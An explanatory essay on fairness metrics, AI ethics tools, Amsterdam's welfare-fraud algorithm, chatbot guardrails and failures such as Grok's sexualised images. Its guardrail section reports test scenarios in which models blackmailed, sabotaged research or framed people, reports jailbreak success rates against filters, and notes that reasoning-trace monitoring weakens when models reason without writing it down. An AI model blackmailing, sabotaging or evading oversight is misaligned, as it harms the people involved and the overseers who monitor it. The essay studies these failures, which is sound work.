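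These experiments used models that are now old. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested newer ones with direct questions, which name a person's group, and indirect questions, which hint at it through the person's characteristics. Three closed models, including GPT-5-mini, had almost no bias on either kind. But when the text did not give an answer, all eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, were more biased on the indirect questions. So the gap has closed for some commercial models, at least on this test. Developers who build on open models still have reason to check for it. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), letting a model reason before it answers reduces indirect bias, but only in some cases.

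Indirect tests are harder to interpret. A model may pair words in a biased way because it learned from human writing which words appear together, and this may or may not affect how it ranks job applicants. Papers also use the word "implicit" differently. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) defines implicit bias as bias inside a model that doesn't show in its ordinary output. By that definition, different treatment of two dialects counts as explicit, but *Dialect vs Demographics* treats dialect as an implicit signal. For anyone who wants to protect people, the dialect experiment is more worrying than the word-pairing test because it involved decisions about a person, and real job applicants also write in different dialects.

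### What happens when the score becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistic governments try to control tends to stop being informative. Ren and colleagues quote the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..."

Chatbot Arena provides a well-documented example from AI. On this website, visitors read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick model had taken second place. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released to the public. When the Arena later ranked the released version, it came 32nd, so the earlier votes, though real, were a poor measure of the model people could use.

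A developer who knows which fairness metric an inspector will check can also tune a system to score well on it without treating people any better overall. A misleading score can also arise by accident. Michael Kearns and colleagues showed in 2018 that a program can appear fair when auditors check a few groups but still be unfair to smaller groups within them. It might, on average, treat women and men alike, and Black and white people alike, but treat Black women worse than everyone else.

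Auditors can keep their tests secret, as Hassabis has proposed. They can also compare a score with a measure the developer didn't choose, as the hospital researchers did when they counted patients' illnesses.

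## Do ethics tools and codes change what gets built?

An accurate fairness test protects people only if it leads someone to change or cancel a product. Randomised experiments are the best way to test whether an ethics tool causes such changes, but most are far removed from real product development. Interviews and case studies are closer to it, but they can't separate the tool's effect from other influences within an organisation.

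### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code changed the decisions of 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, who had at least five years' experience.

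Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then read the same 11 short descriptions of dilemmas, seven of which the researchers had based on posts in an online forum for programmers. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

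One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed cars to pollute less whenever they detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 vignettes.

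The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would have failed to detect a real difference of 20 percentage points on one vignette at least half the time. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics. It measured what people said they would do, and nobody at the imaginary company faced a penalty for breaking the code. A code might work better if developers could lose their licence for breaking it. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier experiments in other fields. Several found that people who had a code made fewer unethical choices, while others found no difference.

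Knowing about the scandal may have mattered more than seeing the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. But knowledge of the story was not randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics.

### Experiments with developers at work

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) measured what developers built instead of what they said. The researchers had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's performance in mathematics. They randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, awareness and technical knowledge of AI ethics, then checked 8.2 million predictions against the actual results of 20,000 people.

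Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had good data. This suggests that a company should examine its data before blaming its programmers. However, the researchers had already chosen what the programs would predict, so the study did not test whether engineers would avoid choosing a bad target, which was the mistake that biased the hospital program.

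Other experiments examine whether developers notice possible harms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) studied practitioners who were not already enthusiastic about responsible AI (RAI). They listed the harms an AI product might cause, first without help and then after reading either an ordinary story or a "sticky" one, designed to be memorable. Those who read sticky stories spent longer on the task and thought of more kinds of harm. Six people left the harms section blank at first, and five of them filled it in the second time. The one who didn't had read an ordinary story.

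In most companies, though, the person who spots a harm works on the product with other people. *AI LEGO* (2025) describes a test of a harm-spotting tool in teams. A developer drafted a plan for an AI system, and a product manager and a designer then separately searched it for choices that could hurt people. Each participant tried two versions of the tool and, for comparison, Google Docs. The scenarios came from a database of real AI incidents. The test included the handover between colleagues, but no one was going to build these systems, so no manager had to choose between preventing a harm and meeting a deadline.

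In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019), developers who used RESOLVEDD, a method from business ethics, showed more responsibility even though they had no motivation of their own to use it. Employers may therefore benefit from requiring such a method even when staff are reluctant, although a greater sense of responsibility does not guarantee a different product.

### What toolkit makers test

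The makers of ethics tools rarely check whether their tools change products. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, listed 243 such tools in late 2022 and chose 27 for variety, including ten software toolkits and five workshop guides. They read 37 publications that discussed how people had evaluated these 27 tools.

Most of these evaluations concerned usability, or how easily people can use a tool as its designers intended. Effectiveness is whether the tool brings about the change it is meant to. For example, researchers might test the usability of a datasheet, which describes a dataset, by checking whether developers can fill it in without help. To test its effectiveness, they would check whether fewer people misuse the dataset afterwards.

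Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly, and two of those studied it. One tried a workshop guide in a classroom, and the other tried one in a series of pilot workshops. Of the other two, one asserted that its workshop guide had affected society, and the other acknowledged that usability measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed. A few others offered case studies or described the developers' own experience with their tool.

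The usual tests also leave out much of what happens at work. Participants mostly used the tools alone, often with the same few public datasets, such as the COMPAS records. Some evaluators recruited only from their own company, and others recruited computer science students. In one evaluation, participants played a team's decision-maker and reviewed an analysis supposedly written by a colleague. They could act on it as they liked, but a real developer might run the same analysis easily and then fail to persuade a manager to delay the launch.

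Berman and colleagues also point out that making a tool easy to use can conflict with its purpose. Many designers want their tools to fit easily into a busy developer's routine. But some of these tools exist because that routine leads to unfair systems, and a tool that never interrupts the routine may not change it.

The researchers chose the tools for variety, so four in 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. Companies may also have unpublished results, but customers and legislators can't use those to decide which tools to buy or require.

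Berman and colleagues recommend learning from education research, where a US government clearinghouse assesses the evidence on teaching methods. A company with 40 product teams could, for instance, give a toolkit to 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare the systems the two groups released over the next year. Staff would move between teams and the toolkit would change, but education researchers face similar problems when pupils change schools.

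### When workers raise a problem

Hollanek and colleagues cite studies showing that industry practitioners seldom use ethics toolkits. Academics design many of them without help from industry, some overwhelm their users with information, and many practitioners don't know that they exist. Better design and publicity could solve these problems.

Wong, who also led the analysis of 27 toolkits, argues in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) that most tools assume the people who notice a problem have the power to fix it. Research on technology workers suggests that they often don't, and better-designed tools would not change that. Business priorities influence technical discussions, and staff often feel that their organisation does not support ethical work. The "ethics owners" interviewed by Metcalf, Moss and boyd worked under similar limits.

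In 2018, for example, Wong interviewed Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. She and her colleagues had learned that one of the company's clients was involved in harming migrant families trying to cross borders. The client wanted help with its installation of the software. Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter explaining that this violated their values, and she felt her immediate manager supported them. When the issue reached senior management, a chief officer replied, in effect, "do your job", and said that an exception would "open a can of worms". The company hired an outside contractor to do the work.

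A checklist would not have helped, because Francine had already identified the harm and reported it. We can't tell from her story how often this happens, and people whose objections succeeded may be less likely to appear as examples in academic articles. But in her case, the company knew about the problem and its product still reached the client.

Wong therefore suggests redesigning companies' decision-making processes, such as the privacy and security reviews many already hold. This is a plausible response to the interviews, but it also needs testing.

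### Amsterdam's safeguards

In Amsterdam, the people in charge wanted the ethical work to succeed. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a program to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published in MIT Technology Review, draws on interviews and city records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the journalists tested the program by having the city run their code on its confidential data and send back the totals.

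The Netherlands had good reason to be careful after its national authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud over six years, partly because of an algorithm. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find more real errors among those it did. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), it also wanted to keep people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid must return the money. By the city's own figures, more than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. It hoped Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

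The city took most of the precautions that advocates of responsible AI recommend:

- It used a type of model that lets staff see how each fact about an applicant affects the score.
- The model considered 15 facts, such as assets and previous benefits. It did not consider gender, nationality or age, and the designers tried to avoid facts that could reveal them indirectly, such as postal codes.
- The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved the project.
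- It assessed the program's effects on privacy and human rights, and listed it in a public register.
- It tested the program for bias, and tested its human caseworkers as well, which organisations rarely do.
- According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in that register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the program too much.

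The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented the plan in the autumn of 2021. At the council's urging, they reduced the number of facts the model would consider and removed age. In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It wrote that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

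### Bias corrected, then reversed

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city then tried it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives the first model's results by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
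| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The city had chosen the second measure as its fairness standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that standard, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

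To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and they did the reverse among the other cases. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

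The correction widened some gaps, as the impossibility theorems predict. The gap in the last row of the table grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and this gap grew too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

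The city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in mid-2023. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was barely more likely to be right. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The journalists also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city had not checked for.

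Lighthouse Reports can explain part of this failure. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The cut-off score was therefore probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed, since a pilot of this size contains few wrongly flagged people in each group.

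The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the pilot only with the caseworkers' earlier record, and the applications may have changed in the meantime.

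In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The program's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still includes the claim that it assesses applications better than staff do.

### Did the safeguards work?

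The people involved drew different conclusions. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said the city may have started with too complicated a system and would not use AI to assess applicants again. De Zwart thought the city had applied every tool that responsible AI recommends to "fundamentally a bad idea". He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, regretted that all the procedures had obscured political questions, such as when profiling people is justified.

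Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* treats the result as a failure of the system despite all this effort, but stopping can also mean that the safeguards worked. The first bias test found a serious fault before it could affect anyone, and the pilot found another before the city adopted the program permanently. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested whether its own welfare-fraud model flagged too many people from vulnerable groups, and it suspended the model only after the journalists investigated. Two cities are too few to prove that testing made the difference, but supporters of testing would expect this contrast.

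This defence fits some safeguards better than others. Expert approval did not predict the failure. The Participation Council asked the city to stop 20 months before it did, but won only changes to the design. The pilot's results had more influence, partly because an elected council was watching. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Company managers usually don't have to explain themselves in public like this, so the same bias test might have less effect in a company.

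Good results would not have answered the council's objection either, because the council questioned whether the city should profile applicants at all. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, doubts that technical work can settle such cases. She says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred, and that it might be better to prevent fraud than to optimise the search for it.

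Stopping the program also did not make Amsterdam's welfare system fair. The city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said many of de Zwart's criticisms applied to the caseworkers too. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

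## Do guardrails prevent harm in products people use?

Amsterdam tested one program in one office and could stop it when the results were bad. A company that offers a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people can't test every request in advance, so it relies on guardrails. Few people doubt that guardrails block some harmful requests, but people disagree about how much harm gets through and whether companies use guardrails when a risky feature attracts users.

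### The layers

Most large chatbots combine several guardrails in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

The first guardrail is in the model itself. After a model has learned to predict text, the company trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's answers. If raters consistently prefer a refusal when someone asks for a sexual picture of a classmate, the model becomes more likely to refuse. This is a learned tendency rather than a rule the model looks up, and it may be weaker in situations the training didn't cover.

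Filters are separate programs that score each message for harm. An input filter scores the user's request before the model answers, and an output filter scores the answer before the user sees it. When a score is above the cut-off the company has chosen, the product may refuse, show a helpline number or alert staff.

Age checks restrict who can use a feature, and usage limits cap how much they can use it, such as the number of pictures or hours per day. A website can ask for a date of birth, but a child can make one up. It can also estimate age from a photograph or from how someone uses the product, or ask for an identity document. These stronger checks collect more private data and turn away some adults.

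Watermarks and labels apply to what the product has made. A label can be a visible notice or a record attached to the file naming the tool that made it. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture, sound or text itself, which a matching program can detect.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known scheme for watermarking text in 2023. Before each word, a secret rule splits the vocabulary in half, and the model is made more likely to choose a word from the favoured half. An ordinary passage of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take seven. If a passage contains 140, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But a watermarked message of 20 words might contain 14 favoured words, and an ordinary message of that length would contain at least 14 about one time in 17. The scheme is therefore little use for short posts, and heavy editing weakens the watermark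 in long ones.

### What the makers have measured

Companies have published some large improvements. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic generated 10,000 prompts designed to get dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons, out of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Filters on both input and output cut the success rate of these prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The filtered model refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests, though it needed almost a quarter more computing power. In a week-long public contest afterwards, 339 people tried to get past a model's filters, and four succeeded at all eight levels.

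OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had retrained its GPT-5 model, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, to improve how ChatGPT responds to people who may be suicidal. It estimated that answers to real users fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm 65% less often afterward. In deliberately difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91%.

Companies can also automate some of this work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude trained other models to behave better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations. Working on one kind at a time, Claude found a fix for each that raised the scores without making the models less capable.

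These results support the makers' claim that guardrails change what products do. They don't show how much harm the guardrails prevent, because they cover models' answers, not what happened to people. An answer that follows clinicians' advice may not help the person who reads it, and a person can try another chatbot if one refuses. A company could learn more by introducing a guardrail in some countries a few months before others and comparing complaints, police reports or hospital visits. Only the companies have the usage data for such a study, and no large company has published one.

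### A good filter at large scale

A filter can perform well in tests and still make an enormous number of mistakes. Suppose users send a chatbot 100 million messages and 0.1% of them are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and has a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95,000 | 999,000 | 1,094,000 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 98,901,000 | 98,906,000 |
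| Total | 100,000 | 99,900,000 | 100,000,000 |

The filter misses 5,000 harmful messages and wrongly flags 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct (95,000 of 1,094,000). This is the same base-rate effect as in the welfare example, but more extreme. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one, so wrongly flagging just 1% of them produces far more flags than the harmful messages do.

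The company could send every flagged message through a second filter of the same quality. If the two filters made errors independently, wrong flags would fall to 9,990, and 90% of the remaining flags would be right. But the second filter would also let through 4,750 harmful messages that the first had caught, nearly doubling the number missed. In practice the gain would be smaller, because similar filters often misclassify the same messages.

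The harm from a million wrong flags depends on what the product does with them. Most of the people flagged lose very little if it adds a helpline number under the answer, but the same filter would be intolerable if it closed their accounts or reported them to the police. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. That is far too many for a company's staff to talk to each of them.

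Filters also wrongly flag posts from some groups more often than others. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues examined collections of tweets that researchers had used to train filters for toxic language. The people who labelled the tweets had more often marked African American English as offensive, and filters trained on these labels learned to do the same. One such filter flagged almost half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with about 9% of those in white-aligned English. Other filters were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if its writer was African American. Such filters could therefore silence some of the people they are meant to protect from abuse.

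As a partial remedy, Sap and colleagues also told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, and the labellers were then less likely to call it offensive. The filters they tested are old and current ones may do better, but confirming that would require measuring the false positive rate separately for each dialect.

### Does trained behaviour carry over to new situations?

Filters depend on recognising a harmful message, and a harmful action by an AI agent may not look like one. Developers therefore also hope that a model will learn to behave well in situations that nobody anticipated. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this hope at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas. In each test, a model had a goal and a chance to achieve it unethically, by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet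 4, a model from 2025, different kinds of extra training and measured how often it still misbehaved. (A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.)

| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI declining very similar temptations | 15% |
| A similar amount, in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
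| 3 million tokens of an AI advising users on the users' own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to match Anthropic's principles | 19% |

Demonstrations of the right action had surprisingly little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. The advice worked as well as the best demonstrations with less than 1/28 of the text, but only if its reasoning was good.

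Kutasov and colleagues then ran a broader automated audit of other situations. Training on near-copies of the test had not reduced misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best. They warn that training directly on a test is risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. Their company had trained its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

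Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues found one method that carried over and one that didn't, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. Lindsey's statement is a judgement, not an experimental result, but it draws on current models, whereas the experiments used older ones in invented scenarios.

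Lindsey adds a reason to worry about the other layers. Developers often look for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing its reasoning down, so monitoring the written reasoning may reveal less of what led to an action.

### Grok and sexual images

Guardrails fail to prevent harm in products mainly because the company chose not to have one, has a weak one, or switched off one that worked. Better engineering helps only with weak guardrails, because the other two failures result from company decisions. The best-known failure of the past year began with a decision to go without a guardrail or to switch one off.

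Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. In the summer of 2025, xAI added a "spicy" mode for sexual content to Grok's picture and video tool. In late December, X made it easy to have Grok alter any photograph on the network. Users could reply to a woman's post and tell Grok to put her in a transparent bikini, and Grok would publish the result under her post. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users also had Grok undress children and place them in sexualised positions.

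Two organisations estimated that a large share of the pictures Grok was posting were sexualised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times used a narrower definition and a nine-day period, and counted at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women among 4.4 million.

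The figure for children is less certain, since it implies that the sample contained only about 100 such pictures. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 pictures as child sexual abuse material, a legal category that may be narrower than "sexualised". The campaign group did not see the users' requests, so its total includes an unknown number of pictures of adults who had consented or were not real people.

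X restricted the feature in two steps:

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could request pictures by replying to posts | Other users could still make them in Grok's own app and elsewhere on X |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for any user | Grok's public posts changed, but its chatbot still complied with most of Reuters' test requests |

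In the Reuters tests, nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, a decrease that could be due to chance. When the reporters sent the same or very similar requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused.

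This comparison shows that the guardrail was technically possible and that other companies already had it. The first restriction was hardly a guardrail, since it only limited the feature to paying users. The second did reduce the number of these images posted publicly, according to Reuters. In June, IBTimes UK reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-made content still on Grok's platform (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026).

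Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. European law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A lawsuit also alleges that xAI did not use "industry-standard guardrails".

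### What regulators had decided by December

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK’s Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that Ofcom called the second restriction a "welcome development" but kept the case open, and that the UK's privacy regulator began its own investigation.

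According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction for this case, and announced that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts. UK law treats AI-made pictures that people share on a social network like any other post. But Katten's *Ofcom’s Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the law doesn't cover chatbots that let users talk only to the chatbot, don't search multiple websites and can't produce pornography.

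Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) records the regulator's latest decision, on 14 October, to narrow the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had identified that, in certain circumstances, accounts without a verified age could still reach pornography behind X's age check. X fixed this guardrail immediately after a regulator with legal powers had examined it, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without a finding. Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding on the original question about Grok.

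The European Commission's case was also undecided on 3 December, the day after the EU's new ban on "nudification" apps took effect. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato did not wait for a regulator and asked the High Court to order xAI to build in permanent safeguards, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

### Chatbots and minors

Outsiders could count Grok's pictures because they were public, but teenagers' conversations with chatbots are private, so most of what the public knows about them comes from lawsuits, leaks and tests with fake accounts.

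Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's filter flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use by getting round its safeguards.

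These are two parties' claims in a lawsuit, but OpenAI separately acknowledged, on the day the parents sued, that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Someone in distress may talk to a chatbot for months, so this guardrail was weakest in the conversations where it mattered most. If the parents' figure is right, the filter did detect the problem, and the failure was in how the product responded. OpenAI has since added parental controls and a program that estimates whether a user is under 18.

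Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, alleging that one of its characters had drawn him into a sexual and emotionally abusive relationship. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of her claims to proceed because they would be grounds for a case if true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided whether the product caused the harm they alleged.

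Tests give some independent evidence of what Character.AI's characters would say. In 2025 two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults talk to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours through accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful exchanges, or about one every five minutes. The groups chose the characters and decided what counted as harmful, so the rate doesn't describe a typical child's experience. Still, the tests show that the company's protections for teenagers, which it had strengthened in December 2024, failed to prevent many harmful exchanges. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

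The clearest evidence of a deliberate choice concerns Meta. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved it. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though it did not allow sexual descriptions of children under 13. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, said the examples were mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked.

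The document shows what Meta's rules permitted, but not how often its chatbots did it. Meta had given one figure that April, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbots had sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors. The company called the newspaper's tests artificial and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' answers to under-18s over 30 days. At that rate, every 100 million answers would include 20,000 with sexual content. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

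Both Meta and Character.AI therefore restricted minors' access, which is simpler than making every conversation safe. But how well this works depends on how accurately the companies can identify minors. If an age check wrongly treats many adults as children, the company will be tempted to loosen it.

### Chatbots' answers about voting

Wrong answers about elections do less harm per case than these failures, but outsiders can check them against official records. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* reported that in a 2024 test, a majority of expert testers rated about half of the answers from five models as inaccurate. One model produced the false answer that people in California could vote by text message.

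Three tests of AI answers to election questions in the run-up to the 2026 midterms gave very different results. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that the share of answers with a factual error fell to zero between autumn 2025 and early 2026, from 6.9% for Google's AI summaries and 8.2% for ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports an error rate of nearly 36% when the company Forum AI put election questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. In November NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 14% of October's answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

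The tests used different chatbots and questions, so the results don't necessarily conflict. In its second round, States United asked about routine matters in three states, while Forum AI's election questions were part of a wider set about the news.

The zero also reflects a change partway through the second round, when Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. These responses contained no statements that could be false. The change is a kind of guardrail, and it does prevent invented deadlines, but afterwards none of the responses recommended the state's official election website, which 55.6% of Google's summaries had mentioned before.

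ChatGPT kept writing full answers and made no factual errors in that round, which is an improvement. But it named the official site in only 39.4% of those answers, and 88.9% of its lists of candidates for governor were incomplete. When users asked for their nearest polling place, it named the site 88.2% of the time. No chatbot can answer that question without the voter's address, so it can do little except refer people elsewhere. States United would like chatbots to do the same even when they could answer the question. That seems a modest request, and companies could meet it without any advance in AI.

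### Labels on AI-made pictures

Leading AI companies promised in 2023 to develop watermarks. A watermark or a record attached to the file helps viewers only if the website showing the picture checks for it and displays a label. This requires cooperation among the company whose tool made the picture, the website and often a third company whose software handled the file in between.

As a test, the Washington Post made a fake video in October 2025 with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches a standard record of a file's origin, and uploaded it to eight social networks. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and they had to click into the description to find it. None of the eight kept the record intact for others to check.

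That was a single video, but a larger test found much the same. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted AI-made pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The networks labelled only about 30% of its 516 posts. Google and Meta both failed to label some content made with their own tools, so disagreement between companies cannot fully explain the missing labels.

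Even perfect labels would do little for the women whose photographs Grok altered, because a sexual deepfake humiliates the person in it whether or not viewers know it is fake. Labels are better suited to preventing deception, for example by a fake picture of a politician. However, if websites label only 30% of AI-made pictures, viewers may reasonably but wrongly assume that an unlabelled one is real.

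### Safeguards that someone switched off

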